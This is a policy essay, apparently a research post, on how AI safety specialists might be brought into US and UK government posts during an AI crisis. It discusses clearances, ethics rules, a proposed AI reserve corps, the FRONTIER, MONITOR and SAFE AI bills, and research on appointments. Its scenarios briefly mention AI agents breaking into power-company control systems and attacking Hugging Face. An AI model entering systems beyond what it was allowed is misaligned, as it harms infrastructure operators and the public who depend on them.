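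Most federal conflict-of-interest rules do not cover contractors, so Moncef Slaoui could keep his GlaxoSmithKline shares while working on Operation Warp Speed as a contractor. A researcher from an AI laboratory could do the same, but would then have no authority over federal staff, and the public would have less protection against biased advice.

Nonprofit researchers are the easiest safety specialists to bring in under these rules. They seldom own shares in their employer, and they qualify for IPA assignments. The Institute for Law & AI suggests they are also more likely than researchers at large technology companies to be citizens, partly because small organizations can rarely sponsor visas. But there aren't many of them, and some work closely with the laboratories they would be investigating.

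### Three candidates after an incident

Suppose AI agents get into the control systems of several power companies, and CAISI asks three people for help. The first is an American researcher who works for the laboratory that built the agents, owns shares in it and has no clearance. The second is a foreign professor at an American university who studies why agents disobey instructions. The third is a former security official who now works at a defense contractor and has a current Top Secret clearance.

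The illustrative timeline below uses the shorter end of the usual ranges. It assumes that nobody made arrangements beforehand and that the researcher works full time as an expert with special government employee status.

| Week | Laboratory researcher | Foreign professor | Former security official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies for a clearance and lists shares | University and agency begin negotiating an IPA assignment | Agency asks to transfer the clearance |
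| 2 | Ethics lawyers review the shares | Answers general questions by telephone | Starts work and reads the intelligence reports |
| 4 | Starts unclassified work that does not affect the employer | Still waiting | Helps prepare options for the White House |
| 8 | Same work | Still waiting | Has attended classified meetings for six weeks |
| 14 | May receive an interim clearance | May start, on unclassified work only | Still in place |
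| 27 | May receive a full clearance | Cannot get one | Still in place |
| 30 | Has used all 130 days for the year | Still limited to unclassified work | Still in place |

The researcher's 130 days are 26 five-day weeks, so they run out at the end of week 29. Even with a fast investigation, that leaves about three weeks of fully cleared work. The Schedule A category for critical needs would be worse, because its 60 days would end around week 12, before even an interim clearance had arrived. The agency could spread out the 130 days by using the researcher only when needed, but that wouldn't fix the slow start.

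Trump signed his June order on AI eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. If the government responded to this incident as quickly, the former official would have seen the secret evidence and helped write the response. The researcher would have spent five weeks on side issues, and the professor would not have started, even if CAISI thought the professor understood the problem best.

The former official could also be delayed until week 6 or later if the agency is slow to accept the clearance, and consulting work for a power company would create another conflict of interest. If the important evidence is unclassified, the professor can analyze it from home, as METR analyzed the Hugging Face attack without joining the government. The researcher could have started in week 2 if the clearance process had been completed a year earlier, although the shares would still be a problem.

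### A reserve of AI experts

O'Brien and colleagues propose a National AI Reserve Corps to do this work in advance. An office in the executive branch would recruit specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits, obtain security clearances for them, and train them alongside federal staff. They would keep their ordinary jobs until called up as special government employees, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" that the White House ordered in June 2026 seems very similar.

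A reserve would probably cost far less than permanent staff with the same skills. Keeping hundreds of specialists on the permanent payroll at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and their knowledge would go out of date. Security clearances for 200 reservists would cost little more than $1 million at the basic rate, about a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. Pay, exercises and an office to run the program would add to that. Without a shared reserve, agencies might also spend the first weeks of a crisis competing for the same few people.

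One objection is that reservists would be hardest to get when the government needed them most. If a laboratory's AI agents had escaped, the laboratory would want to keep its best people. Military reservists have a legal right to return to their jobs, and similar protection would stop a company from punishing researchers who left to serve. But the company could still press them to stay, and they might not want to leave their colleagues during an emergency.

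Advance clearance also doesn't remove the conflict of interest that arises when reservists own shares in AI companies. The program could assign reservists to incidents that involve other companies' models, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced ones, and damage to one may directly benefit another. Companies might also object to a rival's employee examining their systems. Recruiting heavily from nonprofits and universities would reduce both problems, but the program would lose many of the people who know the newest models.

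The choice of reservists could also become political. The Reserve Corps proposal lists several possible hosts, including the White House, the energy and homeland security departments, and CAISI's parent agency. The White House would attract good candidates, but it isn't set up to run such a program, and a new president could easily end it. After what happened to Burns, safety researchers might reasonably wonder whether having worked at Anthropic would rule them out.

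A government with a reserve might also neglect its own staff, who would have to judge the reservists' advice and continue the work after the reservists left. O'Brien and colleagues do not treat the reserve as a substitute for permanent capacity, and also recommend that agencies hire more people who can recruit and assess technical specialists.

None of these objections seems strong enough to reject a reserve, since even one of mostly nonprofit researchers would put some specialists to work in the first days of an incident. Joint exercises might also improve the specialists' chances of a more senior post later, because officials would get to know them before a crisis.

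### The posts in three bills

Congress could also create new posts with real authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The most clearly defined post is in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules for companies' safety plans, license the private organizations that check them, and receive the companies' incident reports and unredacted plans. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, argues that the under secretary would be one of the most important people in the world for regulating advanced AI.

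The commerce secretary would choose this under secretary without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries all need. A secretary who wanted a safety specialist could therefore appoint one within days, but could appoint a political ally just as quickly. For an outsider, this would be the quickest legal route to a post with decision-making powers set out in law.

According to the same LessWrong post, the July text creates the office in a single line among the definitions, with no budget and no special power to hire. Yet the under secretary would have to issue most of the required rules within 180 days. An earlier draft gave similar duties to a director of CAISI, along with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. CAISI was already losing people when the text changed, including Paul Christiano, who had recently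 left.

The July bill would give its strongest power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The under secretary would only be consulted. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, which now sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

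Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has ever had the power to require this. Private verification organizations would do much of the checking, as under the FRONTIER Act, so many of the new technical jobs would be outside government.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used or released them. This would probably create more public jobs for safety specialists than either of the other bills. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. The commerce secretary could block a model's release, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities or require a set level of human oversight. CAISI's director, who now holds a technical post, would then have decision-making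 power.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill in November. Beyer invited more comments from experts and safety leaders (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors have since released a discussion draft. The secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in June 2027, the evaluators' main work would begin in December 2028, a month before the next president took office.

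Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would go much further, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department's secretary would have more authority over AI than any current official, but would almost certainly need Senate confirmation.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire and need to be reintroduced. The new Democratic majorities may be more receptive, though Trump could veto whatever they pass.

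### British appointment rules

The British prime minister can appoint a minister in an afternoon without a confirmation vote. By convention ministers must sit in Parliament, but an outsider can be given a seat in the House of Lords. A British safety specialist could in principle move from a laboratory to a decision post in a week, which would be very difficult in the United States outside the White House. Patrick Vallance became science minister through a Lords seat within days of the July 2024 election, but he had already spent five years advising ministers as the government's chief scientific adviser.

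Ministers can also appoint advisers and the heads of temporary bodies directly, as they did with Kate Bingham and Ian Hogarth. Ordinary civil servants must win an open competition, though departments can make exceptions for urgent short-term posts. Departments mostly handle conflicts of interest through codes of conduct and negotiation with the appointee, so officials could agree the terms of Hogarth's share sales with him case by case.

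The foreign professor would also have a better chance of clearance in Britain. Non-citizens can pass British security vetting, which depends heavily on how long a person has lived in the country, normally five years for the standard check and ten for the highest level. A foreign professor who had worked in London for a decade could see secret evidence that an equally trusted counterpart in Boston could not.

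## What decides who is called

Most people who could legally fill these posts are never considered. An official with little time to fill a vacancy thinks of a few names, asks colleagues for a few more, and then looks for reasons to rule some out. A candidate therefore has to be known to someone involved in the choice and acceptable to everyone who can block the appointment, and a qualification that helps with one requirement can hurt with the other.

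### How presidents weigh loyalty against competence

David Lewis, a Vanderbilt University political scientist who has long studied American political appointments, asks in a review (Lewis 2011) when presidents value loyalty and when they care more about competence or help with a campaign. In *Presidents and Patronage*, Hollibaugh, Horton and Lewis (2014) answer this question with a mathematical model, which they test.

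In the model, a president can appoint a professional, who is certain to understand the agency's problems, or a patronage candidate, who may not understand them but brings some political benefit. The outcome is x = p + u, where p is the policy the agency chooses and u stands for circumstances nobody foresaw, equally likely to fall anywhere between −U and U. A professional sees u and corrects for it. A patronage candidate sees it only with probability q and otherwise misses the target by u. The president's loss grows with the square of the miss, which averages U²/3. In the simplest case, where both candidates share the president's aims and would fully control the agency, the president prefers the patronage candidate if

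b > s(1 − q)U²/3

where b is the political benefit and s is how much the president cares about the agency's results. A severe AI incident would raise s, and probably U as well, because the problem would be unfamiliar. Both changes favor the expert, so the model gives the hopeful argument some support.

For the test, Hollibaugh and colleagues collected background information on 1,307 people whom President Obama appointed in his first six months. They counted an agency as a priority if it was responsible for something he raised in a speech to Congress in February 2009.

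| Background | Average share of an agency's appointees | Estimated difference in priority agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier federal government experience | 45% | +8 points |
| Knowledge of the subject from work elsewhere | 44% | +4 points |
| Earlier experience in the same agency | 26% | +5 points |
| Last job was in politics | 21% | −6 points |
| Served under Clinton or Bush | 14% | +6 points |
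| Doctorate | 7% | +6 points |
| Worked on the campaign | 6% | −4 points |

All seven differences are in the direction the model predicts, but they are small. Three of them, including the one for subject knowledge, pass only the loosest statistical test that Hollibaugh and colleagues used. More than 500 of the appointees held junior political jobs, so the figures are weak evidence about who gets to run an agency. Hollibaugh and colleagues also cite other researchers who argue that priority agencies receive more loyalists and fewer experts.

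For the top posts, *Loyalty-Competence Trade-Offs for Top U.S. Federal Bureaucratic Leaders* is more relevant. It covers 1,372 appointees from the Carter through George W. Bush administrations. Loyalty traded off much more strongly against expertise in a particular policy than against management skill, and these trade-offs were sharper for agency leaders than for their subordinates. This hurts the chances of AI safety specialists, because they mainly offer expertise in a particular policy, and a president can find a loyal manager more easily than a loyal expert.

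*Proponents, Caretakers, and the Dynamics of Administrative Leadership Turnover* examined 860 appointments and found that more loyal leaders lasted longer in agencies that were presidential priorities and left sooner elsewhere. An incident that made AI a priority might therefore make loyalty more important in an agency's leader, even as it increased the demand for expertise. The two sets of findings are consistent if presidents put loyal people in charge of important agencies and experts underneath them.

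President Trump's second administration has tested loyalty at much lower levels of government. Lewis (2026) reports in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* that it has tried to have job applicants write short essays about their favorite Trump executive order and how they would advance his priorities. The administration also has more political jobs to fill. Government Executive (2026) counts about 2,570 political appointees below the Senate-confirmed level in January 2026, roughly 800 more than President Biden had at the same point in his term.

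Trump had withdrawn 53 nominations by late October 2025, according to *Nominees on the run* (Piper, 2025). No president since 2001 had previously withdrawn more than 13 by that point in the first year. Some withdrawals only corrected clerical errors or moved people to better jobs, but Trump did not renominate 35 of the people involved. Piper attributes only four of the withdrawals to insufficient loyalty, but that would be enough to make other candidates careful.

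Choosing people for political reasons can make an agency worse at handling emergencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had an unusually large number of political appointees, partly because of patronage (Lewis 2009). Evaluations found that this made the agency less competent and, in the end, harder to control. A president who remembered Hurricane Katrina would have a selfish reason to want competent people, but could respond by appointing an experienced disaster manager who knew nothing about AI.

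### How officials choose experts to consult

Officials choose advisers less formally. For *Identifying Trustworthy Experts* (2012), Haynes, Derrick and colleagues asked 26 people in two Australian states how they found public health researchers to work with. Eighteen of the 26 were civil servants, and the rest were ministers, former ministers or ministerial advisers.

More than four-fifths of the civil servants said they would find a new researcher mainly through their networks, starting with colleagues. One civil servant could put together a committee within days by looking at who had sat on earlier ones. Three-quarters of the politicians and their advisers also used media profile to find researchers, and one adviser did not know how to find an expert who wasn't prominent in the media. Nobody mentioned a formal procedure. Two advisers avoided meetings with researchers who approached them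 uninvited, and one of them explained that they couldn't tell whether to trust a stranger's advice.

Once the politicians and civil servants had identified a researcher, they looked for competence, integrity and what Haynes and colleagues call benevolence, meaning commitment to the government's reform. Academic reputation was only part of competence. All the politicians and two-thirds of the civil servants preferred researchers who understood how government works. They also wanted independent advice, but kept people who might be "difficult to control" out of confidential discussions. After the government had settled on a policy, they seldom worked with researchers who were not "on our side".

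These officials were unusually receptive, since the study found them by asking influential researchers which policymakers had used research. They were also choosing people to consult, which carries much less risk than appointing someone to office. An AI safety researcher with no contacts would probably do worse with an average official than this study suggests.

Congress leaves a much larger record of whom it consults. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. A quarter came from federal agencies, about 9 percent from corporations, and slightly less than that from think tanks and universities combined. Committees called think tanks and universities more often when they were still exploring a subject. Once there was a bill, they turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could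 help them judge its effects and build support for it. A safety researcher who gets to know a committee only after there is a bill has therefore missed the stage when it most wants research.

Ban and colleagues also found that when one party held Congress and the other the White House, committees called fewer federal officials and more witnesses from think tanks and universities. The difference was especially large on issues the president considered important. President Trump has made AI a priority, so a Democratic Congress may want more testimony from outside AI researchers.

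Politicians also have to defend their choice of expert. *Big voter is watching you* (Hanimann, 2024) suggests that politicians who feel closely watched by voters may lean toward decisions that are easy to justify. If so, a retired general or a Nobel laureate has an advantage over a young model evaluator who knows the systems better.

### What each qualification is worth

A strong technical reputation helps most with technical posts, since the head of a testing program has to know when a test is misleading. It also helps with advisory posts, because an expert's reputation can make a minister's decisions more credible. But a high reputation among AI safety researchers may mean little to an official. One person in the Australian study had confidence in a researcher partly because of "lots of letters after his name". Some respected safety researchers have no doctorate and publish much of their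 work online.

Earlier public service is the most useful qualification for a decision post. It showed the largest difference in Obama's priority agencies, and it helps officials judge other things, such as whether a candidate can keep a secret or carry out a decision they argued against. Even a junior job gives a candidate former colleagues whom officials can call to ask.

Management experience is close to a requirement for decision posts and for running a technical institute, so it seldom settles the choice between two serious candidates. It hardly matters for an advisory post.

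Party history can rule someone out of a decision post under almost any president, and under Trump it can affect lower posts too. Donations are especially risky because federal records list anyone who gives a candidate more than $200, along with their employer. Trump withdrew Ryan Cote's nomination for a technology post at the Department of Veterans Affairs after learning that Cote had given money to Mitch McConnell, a senator from Trump's own party. Campaign work can earn someone a job, but judging by the Obama data, such jobs are more often in agencies the president cares less about. Joining a campaign is therefore not an obvious way into AI policy once AI has become a priority.

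A person's employer affects their chances differently for each of the three kinds of post. People at AI companies know the newest models, and officials ask them for briefings. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist who has long covered policymaking, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2023 that policymakers relied to a strange degree on the people building the systems. But working for a company can count against someone who wants a government post, as Collin Burns discovered. A future adviser is better off working at a university or nonprofit. In the Australian study, six of the eight politicians and advisers mentioned whether the public would see a researcher as independent, but only four of the 18 civil servants did.

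A sponsor helps with every kind of post, but the right sponsor depends on who makes the appointment. The Center for Effective Government notes that presidents choose the most prominent appointees directly and agency heads choose others. Someone who hopes to run CAISI needs an advocate near the commerce secretary, while a future AI czar needs one near the president. The sponsor also has to win over colleagues, which the Commerce Department apparently failed to do for Burns.

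Expertise appears to count as well as connections. *Partisanship, Expertise, or Connections* (2025) reports an experiment on what interest groups want in a lobbyist, a job in which one would expect connections to matter most. The groups wanted both policy expertise and access to decision-makers, and there was little evidence that they valued access more. A government filling an office might choose differently, but a sponsor still needs something good to say about the candidate.

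### Whether to speak publicly about AI risk

Public statements are the hardest qualification to judge because the same article can bring a researcher to the government's attention and give opponents a reason to block the appointment. Suppose two researchers both concluded in 2024 that AI agents would soon break into networks nobody had told them to enter. One wrote this in a newspaper and added that AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. The other told a few colleagues and went on publishing technical papers. After a serious break-in, journalists call the first researcher, who can prove having foreseen it. A White House lawyer reading the same article finds the 30 percent estimate, which is enough for an opponent to use against the appointment. The lawyer would find nothing alarming about the second researcher, but has no reason to consider someone who never made the prediction publicly.

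The best argument for speaking publicly is that politicians find experts through the media and do not call people they have never heard of. A private prediction helps little afterward because anyone can claim to have made one. Silence also hurts the field. Some of its advocates complain that certain think tanks leave extinction out of their public submissions even though their staff discuss it freely in private. If nobody describes loss of control before an incident, officials are less likely to recognize it, and safety expertise will seem irrelevant. A candidate who has hidden strong views may also look dishonest when those views come out.

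The best argument for silence is that an appointment usually needs several people's consent, and one objection can stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that speaking publicly raises the chance that an official considers a researcher from 5 to 20 percent, but also raises the chance that any one reviewer objects from 10 to 30 percent. With four independent reviewers, a researcher who speaks publicly has about a 4.8 percent chance of appointment (0.20 × 0.7⁴), and one who stays quiet has about a 3.3 percent chance (0.05 × 0.9⁴). With eight reviewers, the chances are about 1.2 and 2.2 percent, so silence becomes the better choice. Decision posts generally involve more reviewers than technical or advisory ones.

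Nobody can know in advance which statements will hurt a candidate. Trump withdrew Kathleen Sgamma's nomination to run the Bureau of Land Management in 2025 because of her criticism after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Ian Hogarth's alarming essay did not visibly hurt his standing with a prime minister who shared the concern, while Paul Christiano's forecasts gave critics at a measurement agency something to object to.

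How researchers speak also affects who is called. Half the politicians and a third of the civil servants in the Australian study disliked researchers who came out "with guns blazing", especially with "wild claims or wild predictions". A dated, specific prediction about what AI agents will be able to do is useful evidence of foresight that others can check. A probability of human extinction is much harder to check, though leaving it out may omit the main reason for concern. James Killian avoided this problem because his most important advice before Sputnik was secret, and the president had read it. A researcher at a government institute can build the same kind of record, but it will impress only officials with access to it.

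Making public claims that can be checked therefore seems the better course for someone who wants a technical or advisory post, while someone who wants a post with decision-making power would usually do better to build a quiet record inside government. But the quiet candidate depends on other people having made the danger familiar, and those people may lose their own chance of office by doing so.

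### Advice on preparing for a crisis

The best-known version of the advice to build relationships early comes from Klein's 2023 interview. Klein expected Congress to regulate AI only after something went wrong, such as a death, an infrastructure failure or an enormous scam. Legislators would then pick up ideas that were already "on the shelf", if they came from a source they trusted and had some relationship with. Klein complained that friends who were terrified of AI had never heard of Ted Lieu, a member of Congress working on the subject. In Klein's experience, about seven people end up mattering on almost any issue, and advocates need to find out who those people listen to.

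Events since then support most of this, though not the idea that one can identify the seven in advance. Few people in 2023 would have spent time getting to know a future Treasury secretary's staff. It seems safer to know people in many offices, including junior staff who will later move elsewhere. Klein also warned that attention to an issue often makes it more divisive without producing a law, so even good relationships may have no effect on policy for years.

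In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm gives similar but more practical advice. Advocates should get to know congressional staff, because members of Congress tend to listen to people close to them before outside experts. They should write proposals short enough to serve as the starting point for a negotiation, and show them to the right staff before the crisis. One aim is to be among the first people officials call when they form a commission, which would lead to advisory posts. But gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. Companies can follow the same advice with far more people, so safety specialists would need to offer something the companies can't, such as a reputation for independence.

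Another suggestion is that every AI organization should prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the country, as the coronavirus was about to do that month. Each organization would list specific tasks for the one to three crises it considers most likely and update the list twice a year. It would then use the list to identify which relationships and draft policies it still lacked. Some people reportedly found this kind of planning useful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

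This advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow. Its main weakness is that somebody has to decide when an emergency has begun. An organization that declares one too early will damage its own credibility and that of others in the field, and fear of doing so may make everyone wait too long. A checklist can also help an organization act faster without leading officials to trust that organization. Anthony Fauci, whom advocates of the checklist offer as an example, had spent more than 30 years building the relationships that made him influential in 2020.

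Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, applies the idea to international agreements. It recommends that governments draft treaties and protocols before a crisis, settling their scope and main obligations but leaving some parts adjustable. Its example is an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. The draft was ready years before countries agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The analogy is imperfect because those negotiators knew exactly which chemicals they wanted to restrict, whereas nobody knows what kind of AI incident will come first. Chatham House partly addresses this by proposing modular agreements, but it concedes that governments might still not use them.

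The same recommendations would help AI safety specialists more by expanding the role of the national AI safety institutes. Chatham House recommends that governments give the institutes formal roles in crisis response, place some institute staff close to political leaders, and base rapid-response teams in the institutes' international network. These posts would still be technical and advisory, but the people in them would already be nearby when a leader needed someone.

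Fellowships are the most direct way for a specialist to become familiar to officials. More than 3,700 people applied to the policy fellowship described in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Its fellows develop detailed proposals, which give them a public record of practical work. A placement inside a federal office, such as those Horizon arranges, helps a future candidate more because it also gives them government experience and colleagues who might become sponsors. However, these contacts may soon leave. *Quick exits* (Partnership for Public Service) reports that 934 political appointees below the Senate-confirmed level left in the first 18 months of Trump's second term, more than twice as many as under Biden or Obama.

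### The charge of capture

Critics say these networks let donors or AI companies influence the government from inside. Much of the money for AI safety policy work has come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which has funded Horizon. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A congressional office that accepts a free expert may also get the donors' priorities, even if nobody instructs the fellow.

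The accusation about companies has a different basis. Klein told 80,000 Hours that some people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, think warnings about superintelligence are part of a "ridiculous hype system" that directs money to a handful of companies. He also expected members of Congress to worry that licensing the largest AI developers would create something close to a government-protected monopoly, since big companies can afford the lawyers. A safety specialist who favors licensing can therefore look like an ally of the companies without ever having worked for one.

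Defenders can reply that outside groups have paid for scientific fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and that elected members still decide what to propose. Klein complained that officials already relied on company executives, and they would do so even more if safety specialists stayed away. Many of the rules that safety specialists support would also delay the companies' products or expose the companies to penalties, which suggests that the specialists are not working on the companies' behalf.

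This is a good answer to the charge that the networks serve the companies, but it is less convincing about donors. A foundation that pays for most of the available experts on a subject affects which ideas reach a busy office, whatever its intentions. Publishing every fellow's funding and finding more sources of money would help. Safety specialists also have a practical reason to want these changes, because a politician seeking an independent adviser may reject a donor-funded fellow without checking how independent that fellow is.

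### Seeking office or supplying the officeholder

Someone who cares more about the policy than the job can try to help whoever holds the office. This may work because, as Klein noted, even if a think-tank report has only seven readers, five of them may be congressional staff who have to write something on the subject.

A Federation of American Scientists fellow has written a proposal of this kind. The June 2026 order lets the director of the National Security Agency help set the secret standard for AI models and also apply it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centers would test the models first, and the director would still make the final decision. The testing would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year. An official could adopt this plan without having to give up power, wait for Congress to create a post, or hire the fellow who wrote it.

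Haynes and colleagues conclude that working with civil servants is usually the most effective way for researchers to influence policy. Civil servants take part at every stage and brief ministers on the researchers who approach them. A researcher who went directly to a minister could annoy the department that would have to carry out the idea. But one civil servant said that a large policy must pass so many stages of approval that no single advocate can control the outcome, however good their contacts. People who do staff work can slightly improve many decisions but seldom control any of them.

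Holding office matters most for decisions that nobody can draft in advance. If AI agents were spreading through a power grid, somebody would have to decide within hours whether to order a company to shut down a model that hospitals also used. A briefing paper could explain the considerations, but its author would not be there to notice if officials misunderstood one. But when Congress takes six months to write a law, the author of a good draft might have more effect on it than a cabinet secretary who is busy with other things.

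The two courses also overlap, because helping an officeholder is one of the better ways to find a sponsor. Someone who has spent two years writing accurate briefings for a senator will be an obvious candidate if that senator joins the cabinet. Wanting the job too openly could put a sponsor off. Six of the eight politicians and advisers in the Australian study thought it very important that a researcher's motives were genuine, and one minister said of people who seemed to be promoting their own interests, "you don't go back to those people twice".
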